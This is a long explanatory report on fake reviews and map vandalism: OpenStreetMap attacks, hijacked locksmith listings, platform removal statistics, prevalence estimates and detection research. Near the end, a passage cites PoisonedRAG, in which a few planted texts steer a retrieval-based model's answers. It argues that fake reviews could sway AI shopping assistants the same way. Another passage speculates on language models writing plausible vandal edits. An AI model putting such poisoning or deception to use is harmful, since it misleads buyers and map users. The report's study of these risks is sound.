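Stored copies of the map images can still show vandalism after volunteers have reverted it. OpenStreetMap's servers draw the map in advance as small square images called tiles, and copies are stored on a network of servers close to users and in users' browsers. After a revert, OpenStreetMap's servers have to redraw every affected tile, and the old copies have to expire. Other websites that display OpenStreetMap's tiles keep each one for seven days. After the May 2024 attack, a server that was too busy to redraw a vandalised tile sent out the old image, which was then stored for another seven days. Many people reported vandalism that volunteers had already removed, and others tried to repair data that was already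 correct.

False edits also reach services that copy the map's data rather than its images. In August 2023 a mapper wrote in *Horrors are written on the maps of Russia* that the false names had reached route planners and Nominatim, OpenStreetMap's place search. In a comment on snoozingnewt's post, someone who worked for a Russian municipal organisation that monitors public transport said that strange names had begun to appear on its maps as it kept them up to date.

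In the best-known case of this kind, a vandal gave places around New York City antisemitic names in 2018. Volunteers quickly corrected OpenStreetMap, but the names still appeared in apps that used maps from Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other businesses. This account comes from Big Muddy Blog's *Vandalism of OpenStreetMap* (2026), which draws on Wikipedia. OpenStreetMap's volunteers could not correct Mapbox's copy, and most users of those apps had probably never heard of either organisation.

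A service that updates its map data every minute receives vandalism as quickly as good corrections. One that updates every few months avoids most attacks but misses new roads, and if it copies the data during an attack, it keeps the damage until the next update. During the August 2023 attack, one user considered going back to a copy from the start of the month and pausing updates. In June 2024, some online maps still showed the October 2023 vandalism in Israel because their owners had copied the data during the attack and never updated it.

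### Invented and hijacked businesses

Vandals generally want people to notice their edits, but someone who invents a business does better if nobody notices it is fake. A false listing makes money when a customer rings the number on it. The person who answers can overcharge for the job or, like the "lead generators" whose pages Yelp removes, sell the enquiry to another firm.

In 2025, Google described a group that controlled more than 10,000 listings, according to Android Central's *Google Maps doubles down on preventing fake reviews*. Its members impersonated real locksmiths, took over unclaimed Business Profiles and overcharged the people who called. A profile is unclaimed if the business's owner has never registered with Google as its owner. The owner may not know the profile exists, and so may not be watching it.

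A fraudster who takes over an existing listing instead of inventing one gets a business that is already on the map. The listing may also have years of genuine reviews, so the fraudster doesn't have to buy fake ones. Google has trained a version of its Gemini model to look for listings that suddenly change category, for instance from café to plumber, because such changes are unlikely to be genuine. Google says the model blocked thousands of suspicious edits in the first part of 2025.

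Locksmiths suit the scheme because they travel to the customer. The first customer to visit an invented restaurant would discover that it doesn't exist, but people locked out of their homes never see the locksmith's premises and are unlikely to compare prices. The other trades that Yelp names as prone to false pages have the same features.

The number of listings matters because people usually look for somebody nearby, so each false address attracts callers from only one area. At a hypothetical rate of one call per listing per month, 10,000 listings would bring the group 120,000 calls a year. Android Central doesn't report the group's earnings.

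Each of the owner checks described in the first section covers only part of what a customer wants to know. Entering a code from a postcard shows that somebody collects the post at that address, and answering a call shows that the number works, but neither shows that the business has a trained locksmith. The locksmith network also impersonated real firms, so a customer who looked up the firm's name might have found a genuine business.

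### Search-marketing spam

Businesses also add themselves to OpenStreetMap to rank higher in Google's search results. *Improving the Behavior of Search Engine Optimizer (SEO) Companies* (PeanutButterRemedy, 2019) describes a company that sells better search rankings and puts its clients' names and websites in as many places as possible, including OpenStreetMap. This is not vandalism in itself, since OpenStreetMap welcomes accurate entries for real businesses, but mappers objected because the company ignored many of their guidelines. When a real shop is added in the wrong place with advertising copy for a name, someone still has to correct the entry.

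Most spam on OpenStreetMap never reaches the map. By September 2025 the project had removed roughly 9.5 million accounts, mainly because spammers had created them purely for search marketing, and most of those spammers had posted only on their own profile pages. An administrator estimated that another 1.5 million such accounts were still waiting for removal. These totals are far higher than the 6,500 accounts of August 2023, but they are weak evidence of how much of the map is false.

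### Where generative AI comes in

The Data Working Group's reports on the 2023 waves describe scripts and bulk accounts but do not mention generated content. Writing the same slur on 57,000 objects does not require a language model. The June 2024 vandal seems to have registered the accounts by hand. In the locksmith case, the AI Google described was its own, used to find the listings.

Any account of what language models could add is therefore inference. Their most obvious use would be writing names. The false names of August 2023 were recognizable because of their capital letters and because they were completely different from the names they replaced. A model could suggest thousands of street names that suit the local language and look right to anyone who does not live there. It could also write a sensible comment for each changeset and answer volunteers' questions. It could write the scripts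 too, which would help vandals who cannot program, though the vandals of 2023 managed without it.

The people who wrote insults across Moscow wanted readers to see the insults, but somebody who wants a false entry to survive has more reason to make it plausible. Plausible false entries don't require AI. Big Muddy Blog recounts that in 2012 Google dismissed two "rogue contractors" who had entered false data in OpenStreetMap, including one-way streets that ran the wrong way. Reversing a one-way street is a small change, and it looks normal on the map until somebody drives down the street.

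Generated text has already appeared in discussions about map edits. In *OSM_PGM_TR blocked by Fizzie-DWG*, the moderator Fizzie-DWG temporarily blocked a mapper who had not followed the project's rules for importing data in bulk. The mapper had written a page about the planned edits and a forum post, but the moderator complained of apparent "walls of AI text" and said that these did not count as communicating with other mappers. The moderator also asked where the data came from, but did not accuse the mapper of vandalism.

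## How many contributions are fake, and how many are written by AI?

Nobody knows what share of the reviews on any large site is fake. Platforms publish the number they remove, and researchers run detectors over samples of reviews and count the ones flagged. Neither number measures the share of fakes, though people often quote them as if they did. Removed reviews are no longer on the site, and flagged reviews may be genuine. Most of these figures also don't measure how many reviews AI wrote.

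### What the platforms removed

Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews on Maps in 2025 and published more than 1 billion, according to Samantaray. If no review is in both totals, Google blocked or removed about 23% of the reviews it received. PPC Land's *Google Maps now shows removed review counts in Germany* gives a similar figure, roughly 22% of "all review activity". That figure is fair, but it doesn't mean that 22% of the reviews on Google Maps are fake.

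Google rejects an even larger share of map edits. Samantaray says that Google blocked 79 million in 2025 and that users suggested 80 million. The 80 million are presumably the edits Google accepted, since otherwise it blocked almost all of them. That would mean Google rejected about half of all edits. For 2024, *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* (Leader, 2025) gives more than 70 million blocked edits, and Google's *Transparency Report* gives 94 million published. Google also removed over 13 million fake listings in 2025. OpenStreetMap has no comparable total because it doesn't reject edits before publication.

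Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). It removed 4.5 million of 61 million (7.4%) in 2024 and 6.1% in 2023, as TechInformed reported. Tripadvisor (2025) counted 2.7 million fraudulent reviews among the 31.1 million it received in 2024. Amazon says it blocked "hundreds of millions" of suspected fake reviews in 2025, but it doesn't say how many reviews it received, so outsiders can't calculate the share.

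| Platform and year | Reviews received | Reviews counted | Share | What the platform counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, 2025 | about 1.29 billion | 292 million | 23% | Reviews that broke any rule |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | Fake reviews |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million | 9% | Fraudulent reviews |
| Yelp, 2025 | 22 million | about 2.4 million | 11% | Reviews that staff removed for any reason |
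| Amazon, 2025 | not given | hundreds of millions | unknown | Suspected fake reviews |
| Yelp, 2025 | 22 million | nearly 500,000 | 2% | Suspected AI-written reviews |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 214,000 | 0.7% | AI-written reviews |

### Google's figures since 2019

Google has published a total for every year since 2019, and the number of rejected reviews has nearly quadrupled.

| Year | Reviews blocked or removed | Fake listings |
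|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 75 million | 4 million removed |
| 2020 | 55 million | nearly 3 million blocked or removed |
| 2021 | 95 million | 7 million removed, 12 million attempts stopped |
| 2022 | 115 million | 20 million attempts stopped |
| 2023 | 170 million | 12 million blocked or removed |
| 2024 | 240 million | 12 million blocked or removed |
| 2025 | 292 million | 13 million removed |

Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content* attributes the only fall, in 2020, to the pandemic, when people went out less and wrote fewer reviews. Google mostly credits its own software for the increases. Gupta (2023), in *New ways we tackle fake contributions on Google Maps*, cites updated models. Pritchett (2024), in *How machine learning keeps contributed content helpful*, attributes much of the 2023 rise to a new algorithm that checked daily for longer-term patterns,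 such as one account leaving the same review on several businesses.

Fraud also changes from year to year. Pritchett describes a 2023 scam that promised people well-paid online tasks, such as writing fake reviews, if they paid a small fee. In a few weeks, Google caught more than five million attempted reviews connected with the scam, about 3% of the year's total.

Google published about 1 billion reviews a year in 2024 and 2025, so general growth does not explain the 22% rise in rejections in 2025. Either people submitted more bad reviews or Google caught a larger share of them, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

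The figures for fake listings are even harder to compare over time, because in some years Google counted listings it had removed and in others it counted attempts to create them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* (2026) gives 19 million for 2021, which is the sum of the two. The column's peak in 2022 may only reflect a change in what Google counted.

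### Why a removal count is not prevalence

Removal counts include a lot besides fake reviews. Yelp's staff removed 11% of reviews in 2025, compared with 3% in 2024, according to Yelp's earlier report, but fake reviews did not necessarily increase as much. Yelp closed over 1.3 million accounts in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. About 890,000 of them belonged to airline phone-support scams, which apparently use fake accounts to advertise false help lines. When Yelp closes an account for deception, it also removes the account's reviews, so much of the increase in removals may have come from these scams.

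Platforms also remove user-reported reviews for many reasons. Yelp removed over 193,700 reported reviews in the United States in 2025, and only a quarter of them failed its test of first-hand experience.

Tripadvisor's count is closer to a count of fakes, but it uses a broad definition. It includes any review whose author knowingly submits biased or second-hand content to manipulate a business's reputation. Some hotels reward staff whose names appear in reviews, and the staff then ask relatives to write one. Tripadvisor linked 360,000 removed reviews to such schemes. Owners, staff and other people connected with a business wrote 54% of the fakes it detected. Paid reviews made up only 4.8%, or about 130,000, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. Professional brokers may well be better than employees' relatives at avoiding detection,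 so their true share could be higher.

Some removals are mistakes. Search Engine Land's *Google Maps removed policy-abiding reviews from Local Guides* reports that Google accidentally deleted genuine reviews by members of its programme for regular contributors and took weeks to restore them. Google also removes edits it cannot verify, even if they break no rule. Samantaray calls the 79 million blocked edits "inaccurate or unverified", so they probably include many honest errors and some correct changes that nobody could confirm.

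A count also rises when a platform improves its detection or tightens its rules. Tripadvisor detected more than twice as many fakes in 2024 as in 2022. Becky Foley, its head of trust and safety, told CNBC that this did not mean the number of fakes had doubled, because the company had become stricter about incentives and better at detecting fakes. In 2024, Trustpilot introduced software that looks for signs that someone bought a review. Its count of fakes then rose by 73% in 2025, while submissions rose by 15%. Trustpilot says that bad actors are using AI to work on a larger scale. Better detection and the use of AI could each explain part of the increase.

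Finally, a removal count leaves out every fake that got through, such as the reviews Which? bought for its invented company. How many get through depends on recall, the share of all fakes that are caught. Suppose that all 292 million reviews Google rejected in 2025 were fake. If Google caught 90% of fakes, there were 324 million in total and 32 million got through, or about 3% of the 1 billion published reviews. If it caught half of them, another 292 million got through, or about 29%.

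Removals can also lead to more removals. A broker like Reputifly, which replaced reviews that platforms took down, may submit several reviews to get one published, and each one a platform catches adds to the platform's removal count.

Google reported in *How we kept information on Maps reliable in 2021* that less than 1% of the content viewed on Maps was fraudulent or abusive, and it gave a similar figure for 2019. This measure covers photos and business information as well as reviews, and it gives more weight to popular places because more people view them. A few fake reviews of a little-known plumber would hardly affect it, though they could matter a lot to that plumber's customers. Google can also count only the abuse it has recognised.

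### The British government's estimate

Researchers outside the platforms cannot see what a site rejects, so they estimate the share of fakes among published reviews. The British government commissioned the most detailed of these studies, Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023). It estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in three common product categories on popular shopping sites were fake.

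The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on products that He and colleagues had found in Facebook groups where sellers buy reviews and on 2,714 competing products. The most useful input was a network in which two products are linked if at least one person reviewed both. Sellers who buy reviews rely on a fairly small pool of reviewers, so their products tend to be closely linked. The text of the reviews did not improve the model's accuracy, so the researchers left it out.

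They then applied the model to about 1.8 million Amazon reviews. It flagged 11.1% of reviews for home and kitchen products, 11.5% for sports and outdoor goods, and 12.9% for electronics. The shares showed no clear trend over time.

The upper figure of 15% depends on eight other shopping sites, where the model flagged between 32.5% and 46.1% of reviews. These sites supplied only about a ninth of the reviews, but they raise the average from about 12% to 15%. Alma Economics advises considerably more caution about their results. On a small site, few people review more than one product, so the network has few connections and gives the model less information.

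Even the Amazon figure is less reliable than it looks. The model classified more than 99.9% of reviews correctly in testing, which is suspiciously high. The researchers knew which products had bought reviews but not which reviews were bought, and the model's inputs mostly describe products. If reviews of the same product were in both the training and test data, the model could score almost perfectly by recognising the product. It may also have classified honest reviews as fake because other reviews of the same product had been bought.

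The Amazon reviews in the study end in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. The study covers only products, so it gives no direct evidence about reviews of restaurants or locksmiths. The claim in its policy section that at least 10% of all product reviews on such sites are likely to be fake is stronger than its method supports.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The 11% to 15% is the share of reviews the model flagged, without any correction for its mistakes. Epidemiologists use a simple correction for the same problem when they estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test.

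Let p be the true share of fakes and f the share of reviews that the detector flags. The flagged reviews consist of fakes that it catches and honest reviews that it flags by mistake, so

f = recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

The hypothetical detector in the first section flagged 12.5% of reviews, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The formula gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10%, which matches the actual share of fakes in that example.

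Suppose a detector with 90% recall flags 5% of the reviews on a site. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the true share of fakes is 4 / 89, or 4.5%. If the rate is 4%, the true share is 1 / 86, or 1.2%. If the rate is 5%, the estimate is zero, and every flagged review could be a mistake. Recall matters much less when fakes are rare. Lowering it from 90% to 80% in the first case only raises the estimate from 4.5% to 5.1%.

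A larger sample reduces random error but not the detector's error rates. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of honest reviews will do so whether the sample has two thousand reviews or two million. The researcher needs to know the detector's error rates on the kind of reviews in the sample, which may differ from its rates on the test data.

Alma Economics could not measure the model's error rates on the Amazon reviews, because nobody knew which of those were fake. If the model had 90% recall there and a 5% false-positive rate, the estimate of 11% to 15% would become roughly 7% to 12%. With the same recall and a 10% false-positive rate, it would fall to between 1% and 6%. With a 1% false-positive rate and only 50% recall, the true share would instead be between 20% and 29%. These error rates are hypothetical, but none is absurd for a model trained on one set of products and applied to another.

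### Estimates from companies that sell detection

Companies that make detectors have published higher figures. A government study by Alma Economics cites an estimate of 31% from Fakespot, which made a tool for checking product reviews. Alma Economics averaged this with its own result to help decide how many fake reviews to show people in a shopping experiment.

The press release *Survey reveals 85% of Brits place value in reviews* (2024) puts the share of fake reviews at over a third. It Works Media, a search-marketing agency, produced it with TruthEngine, a company that detects fake reviews. The release gives the government's figure as 15%, the top of the range, and says the problem is much bigger. TruthEngine has an interest in that conclusion, since a high estimate strengthens the case for buying its service.

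A source with a stake in the result can still be right, but a report that a third of reviews were flagged is hard to interpret without the detector's error rates. If a detector catches 80% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones, then flagging a third of all reviews implies that about 22% are fake. Platforms also have a stake, since large removal totals make them look vigilant and they would rather not suggest that many fakes remain.

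### How many reviews does AI write?

The estimates from Alma Economics, Fakespot and TruthEngine concern fake reviews, whether people or AI wrote them. Tripadvisor and Yelp also count the AI-written reviews they detect. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 in 2024, or 0.7% of submissions, and Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 in 2025, or 2.3%. Yelp's higher share may reflect the later year, different detectors or different users.

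Neither number measures AI-written fakes. In the CNBC interview on NBC DFW's site, Foley said that most AI-written reviews on Tripadvisor are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who want more polished prose. The company removes them anyway because it does not want a "sea of sameness". Adding Tripadvisor's 214,000 AI-written reviews to its 2.7 million fraudulent ones would therefore not give the total number of fakes.

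The same correction applies to the share of AI-written reviews, because AI-text detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI text. If Yelp's software had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the true share of AI-written reviews would be about 1.4%. With 30% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, it would be about 7%. A detector that rarely flags human writing could easily miss most AI text.

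*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) instead measures how reviews change when AI becomes cheaper or better. Across more than 72,000 companies, the share of one-star reviews rose and the share of five-star reviews fell in the seven days after language model launches and price cuts. The shares of two-, three- and four-star reviews did not change noticeably. The paper suggests that businesses may be shifting their use of AI from praising themselves to attacking competitors. It also finds that suspected AI-written reviews sometimes arrive in bursts, mostly on days when a company receives a moderate number of reviews.

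This evidence is indirect. Unhappy customers can use a new chatbot too, and complaints are often longer and more tedious to write than praise, so a rise in one-star reviews after a launch might include genuine complaints that people would otherwise not have posted. The pattern is also only a change in the mix of ratings over a week, so it does not show what share of all reviews is fake or written by AI.

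## What do fake contributions do to buyers, businesses and volunteers?

Researchers can measure what fake reviews do without knowing how many there are. They can put some on an imitation shopping site and see what people choose, or follow real products before and after their sellers buy reviews. Both methods suggest that fakes steer people towards worse products, though the harm to buyers depends a lot on which products have them. There is less evidence about slower damage, such as readers losing trust in honest reviews and volunteers getting tired of repairing a map.

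### What a fake review costs a buyer

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked a representative sample of 10,000 people from the British population to shop on a site that resembled Amazon. Each person chose a type of product and then picked one of five models at the same price, of which one was poor, three were average and one was very good. A control group saw no fake reviews, while five other groups saw different versions of a page with fake praise for the poor model. Some participants also received a short educational message meant to protect them from fakes. The consumer group Which? helped design and run the experiment.

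Which? said in its own 2020 report on the experiment that the fake reviews made people more than twice as likely to choose the poor product. Akesson and colleagues estimate that people lost about 12 cents for each dollar spent, because the products they chose were worth that much less to them than the ones they would otherwise have chosen. The educational message reduced the loss by 44%, to about 7 cents.

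The 12 cents doesn't apply to all online shopping, because the fakes in the experiment always promoted the worst of the five products, which cost as much as the best. In He and colleagues' study of Amazon products with purchased reviews, most already had decent ratings, and a shopper who buys one decent toaster instead of another loses very little. Alma Economics estimated for the British government that the text of fake reviews costs consumers between £50 million and £312 million a year. British shoppers spend more than £100 billion online annually, so a 12% loss on everything would come to at least £12 billion. Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. The government's figure leaves out inflated star ratings, for example, and the 12 cents applies only where a poor product has fake praise.

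Sales data suggest that at least some bought reviews promote poor products. A study by He and colleagues followed products on Amazon before and after their sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook. INFORMS's summary, *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales*, reports that buying reviews raised ratings for a short time and increased sales. When the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. Those one-star reviews presumably came from customers who had believed the bought reviews.

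### Do readers stop believing honest reviews?

A high rating is useful only if good products are more likely than poor ones to have it. Suppose a shop has 100 good products and 100 poor ones, and 80 of the good and 20 of the poor have high ratings. A buyer who picks a highly rated product has an 80% chance of getting a good one. If sellers then buy enough fake reviews to give 32 more poor products high ratings, only 80 of the 132 highly rated products are good. The buyer's chance falls to 61%, and a high rating becomes weaker evidence of quality even for honest sellers' products.

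A shopper who has never heard of fake reviews will take an inflated rating at face value and will often be disappointed. Another who thinks sellers buy nearly all ratings may ignore them and pass over a good product. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) tried to measure both problems on Amazon. They tracked products whose sellers were buying reviews, and they asked shoppers how common fakes were, paying them for accurate answers. They then built a model of how shoppers choose and used it to simulate a market with fewer fakes or more trusting customers.

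In the simulations, fake reviews left consumers worse off and moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones. Because shoppers trusted ratings less, honest sellers had to charge lower prices, but according to UCLA Anderson Review, the savings did not make up for the bad purchases. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size, because the results depend on assumptions about how shoppers would behave in a market nobody has observed.

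People do not seem very suspicious of the reviews they read. The University of South Florida's *From trust to doubt* (2025) describes research in which consumers overwhelmingly believed reviews, including ones they should have doubted. Psychologists call this truth bias, the tendency to assume that other people are telling the truth. Someone can know that fake reviews are common and still believe the one they are reading.

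In the British shopping experiment, fake reviews also had a larger effect on people who shopped online more often, which is a reason to doubt that experience protects people. Frequent shoppers may rely on ratings more. The effect was smaller on people who did not trust customer reviews. Distrust helped them because the fakes all praised a poor product. On a site where most reviews are honest, the same distrust would sometimes lead people to reject good advice.

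Survey results are gloomier than those of the experiments, and companies with something to sell paid for most of the surveys. BrightLocal, which sells software for managing local search rankings and reviews, surveys American consumers every year. The share who said they trusted online reviews as much as personal recommendations fell from 79% in 2020 to 42% in 2025, a large drop even if the survey is imperfect. But the question compares reviews with the advice of friends and family, and people who trust reviews less than a friend's advice can still use them to choose a restaurant.

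BestLyfe Group's *Nearly 9 in 10 Consumers Oppose AI-Generated Reviews, New Research Shows* (2026) describes a YouGov survey, commissioned by Yelp, of more than 2,350 people who already used reviews to decide what to buy. Of these, 83% said they would avoid a business if they learned that it had fake or paid-for reviews, and 88% opposed AI-generated reviews, which supports Yelp's policy of banning them. The survey left out people who had given up on reviews altogether, and it doesn't show a trend because it reports answers from only one year.

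### Why an honest business might buy fakes

If a competitor gains sales from fake reviews, an honest owner has a reason to buy some too. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied which businesses cheat, using about 316,000 Yelp reviews of roughly 3,600 Boston-area restaurants. Boston University, where Zervas taught, reported in 2013 that the worst offenders were restaurants trying to offset bad reviews. Chain restaurants cheated least, probably because customers already know what to expect. Restaurants also seemed to attack competitors that served the same kind of customer.

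Luca and Zervas could not tell which reviews were fake, so they used the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out, about 16%, as a proxy. The university's article reported that at least 16% of reviews were fake, which the data do not show. Singhal and Pacheco found that Yelp hides more reviews by less established users, so a restaurant that attracts many first-time reviewers could wrongly appear to be cheating. But that bias would not easily explain why restaurants with new direct competitors had more suspicious negative reviews.

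In an earlier study of Seattle restaurants, Luca found that an extra star on Yelp increased revenue by 5% to 9%, and that the effect came from independent restaurants, not chains. If the effect is even across the scale, half a star would be worth roughly 2.5% to 4.5%. For a restaurant that takes in $1 million a year, that is $25,000 to $45,000, far more than a broker would charge.

Businesses may be most tempted to use fake reviews themselves after an attack, because honest reviews repair a rating so slowly. A restaurant with 100 reviews averaging 4.8 drops to about 4.2 after 20 fake one-star reviews. If the platform leaves them up, the restaurant needs 380 genuine five-star reviews to get back to 4.8. A small restaurant could take years to collect that many.

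A similar case occurred in Philadelphia in the autumn of 2025. Bazik, of the restaurant Provenance, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that people who had read about it in *Bon Appétit* would see its 4.2 rating on Google and might ignore the magazine. The paper also quoted Kay Dean, who runs the watchdog site Fake Review Watch, as saying that each extortionist may target hundreds of businesses a day in the hope that even one pays.

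In Chicago, Alpana Singh's restaurant received 15 one-star reviews within a few hours. Singh recognised some of the names from other restaurants' pages. One poster she contacted asked for $200 to remove the review, and she refused to pay. Google took the reviews down within 24 hours, but Axios' *Fake reviews, real consequences for Chicago restaurants* (2025) reports that the overall rating remained damaged. A plain average should recover once the false ratings are gone, so the displayed score may have been slow to update or depended on more than the average.

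None of this proves that victims go on to buy fake reviews. Provenance and Alpana complained publicly, which would be odd for businesses planning to buy them. The Boston results show that cheating is more common where reputations are weak and competition is close. That fits the idea that pressure leads businesses to cheat, but it fits dishonest owners looking for an easy gain equally well. Local Impact, a reputation-management company, surveyed 400 owners and managers of American local businesses in April 2026 and described fake reviews as a near-universal experience. Most felt that they were dealing with the problem without much help. The company sells that help, and owners who have had trouble with fake reviews may have been more likely to respond.

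### What happens to a business that is caught

Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports that businesses that use fake praise can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust. It describes a study by Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, that seems at first to contradict the research on Amazon. The study looked at Yelp's Consumer Alert, a prominent banner that Yelp puts up, usually for about 90 days, on the pages of businesses it suspects of manipulating reviews.

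The study measures the effect of being caught in public, and He and colleagues measured the effect of fakes that mostly went unnoticed, so both results can be true. An owner who buys fakes is making a bet. If buying them brings a gain of g when nobody notices and a loss of L when the platform exposes the business, and the chance of exposure is q, then the bet pays on average when

(1 − q) × g > q × L, which means q < g / (g + L).

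If exposure costs a business three times as much as the fakes bring in, cheating pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%. The George Mason study covers the cost of exposure but does not give the chance of it, which depends on how many cheats Yelp misses.

Cao says that Yelp relies substantially on reports from consumers and business owners to find manipulation, so the businesses with banners may be the clumsier cheats or those with watchful rivals. They may also have been in trouble already, since the Boston study found more cheating among restaurants with bad reviews. A researcher has to separate any decline already under way from the effect of the banner. Some press coverage went much further than the banner study. George Mason University's *Research News* lists an October 2026 article on the food site Eater whose headline says that fake reviews aren't worth it even for desperate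 restaurants. That is probably good advice, but the claim holds for the average cheat only if the chance of exposure is high enough.

Platforms have mixed incentives to expose fake reviews. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026) finds that consumers who see an alert penalise the business and think better of the platform. But Gandhi and colleagues' work suggests that a platform can profit from fakes that customers believe. UCLA Anderson Review says that Amazon's revenue would in theory be highest with many fake reviews and trusting customers, while the abstract of *Misinformation and Mistrust* says that fakes ultimately harm the platform. The two statements describe different situations, because customers stop being so trusting when they learn about the fakes. A platform might well earn more in the short run by ignoring fakes and lose more later.

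Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that fake negative reviews on Apple's App Store pushed the targeted apps higher up the charts. One possible explanation is that the charts reward activity, so a burst of bad reviews counts as a sign of interest. It would be surprising if the same thing happened to a restaurant on Google Maps, where the average rating is next to the name and customers often sort by it.

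### AI summaries and shopping assistants

More and more buyers never read the reviews themselves. Amazon began showing AI-written summaries of customer reviews in 2023, and Google added summaries by its Gemini model to Maps in 2024. Shopping assistants also recommend products or buy them. Fake reviews can influence buyers through these tools even if the buyers would have spotted them on the page.

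Someone who reads the reviews can notice an odd one, or click on a reviewer's name to see what else the account has praised. A summary usually omits reviewers' names and histories, so the buyer relies on the platform to remove the fakes first. Amazon said in 2023 that its summaries use only reviews from verified purchases. This rule does not exclude reviews by the Facebook recruits, whose purchases are real.

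AI shopping assistants respond to ratings much as people do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a mock marketplace where each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews varied at random. The models tended to prefer cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, but how strongly they did so differed widely between models. A seller who raises a product's rating with bought reviews would therefore probably gain sales from assistants too, though the number would depend on which assistant customers use.

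It is harder to say how few fakes would be enough. The closest evidence comes from systems that search a collection of documents before answering a question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) found that planting five texts for each question in a collection of millions could produce the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection gives little protection because such systems read only the few documents that seem most relevant. By contrast, five fakes among a thousand reviews barely change an average star rating.

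Fake reviews could mislead shoppers who ask an AI assistant narrow questions. A restaurant may have 900 reviews, of which only three mention whether the kitchen is safe for someone with a nut allergy. An assistant that looks for the relevant reviews will base its answer on those three, and a few fakes could outnumber them. This is an inference from *PoisonedRAG*, which did not test reviews. The marketplace experiment changed ratings and review counts but did not plant fake text among genuine reviews. Both used models that are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead or may fail in other ways.

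### What vandalism costs volunteers

False edits take up OpenStreetMap volunteers' time. Cleaning up after the June 2024 attack took more than three hours. If four people worked throughout, which is a guess, that was about 13 hours of labour they could have spent drawing footpaths or adding shops.

The work can also be unpleasant. Volunteers who get floods of bot messages or unfounded complaints while fixing street names have little reason to do it again except that they care about the map.

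It is difficult to show that experienced mappers leave because of false edits, since people stop mapping for many reasons, such as starting a new job or finishing their town, and few announce it. The best evidence on how vandalism affects a volunteer project comes from Wikipedia, where the number of active editors began to fall in 2007. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) traced much of the decline to the defences against bad edits. Experienced editors used semi-automated tools to reject vandalism quickly, but they also rejected more and more well-meant edits by newcomers, who were then less likely to stay.

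According to a complaint on OpenStreetMap's forum, the project's limit on new accounts stopped people from saving their work at Missing Maps events, where volunteers map places for humanitarian agencies. Someone who spends an evening tracing buildings and then loses the work may not come back. Review sites also risk losing contributors when they hide or delete honest reviews.

### What false map data costs everyone else

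Most map vandalism is a nuisance to the people who see it. An insult in place of a street name embarrasses the company whose app displays it, but drivers can usually still find their way. Deletions are worse, because a route planner cannot send anyone down a street that is missing from its data. Invented businesses, such as the false locksmiths, cost their customers money directly.

Organisations that use OpenStreetMap's data have to pay for checks if they want to avoid copying false edits. From 2020 Meta published Daylight, its own checked version of the map, which other companies could also use. A small transport agency or charity is unlikely to have staff to check the data, so it depends on volunteers to find false edits before it copies them.

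The most serious risk is that somebody follows a wrong map into danger. In September 2022 Philip Paxson died in Hickory, North Carolina, after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family says in a lawsuit that he was following Google Maps, and that a local resident had used the "suggest an edit" feature in 2020 to report that the bridge was gone. Nobody had falsified the map, but a company that receives tens of millions of bad edits a year has to be cautious about every edit submitted through the same form, including a correct report of a missing bridge.

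## Can AI-made reviews and map data be recognised from their content?

If false contributions looked different from genuine ones, a program could judge each review or map edit from its content alone, and platforms could easily prevent much of this harm. Researchers have tried to build such programs since long before chatbots, with results ranging from nearly perfect to no better than chance. Much of that variation comes from differences in the texts they tested.

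### Early experiments

In the best-known early study, published in 2011, Myle Ott and colleagues collected 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews of Chicago hotels, which they presumed were honest, and paid people online to invent 400 more. Three students who judged a sample did little better than chance, and the best of them was right about 62% of the time. A program that learned from word counts was right almost 90% of the time. The presumed honest reviews had more physical details, such as descriptions of the bathroom, and the invented ones had more about the purpose of the trip and who was on it.

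People wrote all of those fakes, but Joni Salminen and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write 20,000 fake Amazon-style reviews. Human readers struggled to pick them out, while a program trained to detect them did well. In the survey for *Combat AI With AI* (2023), people could not reliably recognise restaurant reviews that GPT-3, a later model, had generated from reviews by Yelp's "elite" members.

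These researchers made their own fakes because no site can supply a list of reviews that are certainly fake. Fakes made for an experiment may differ from the ones that brokers sell, a weakness this study shares with much of the research on detection.

### Fifty reviews, 288 people and seven chatbots

For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Weiyao Meng and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT o1, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, write 25 more. They had it copy the habits of real reviewers, who mostly write briefly and often misspell words. They recruited 300 people in the UK, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the 288 with complete data. Each person judged all 50 reviews and saw details of the product but nothing about the reviewer.

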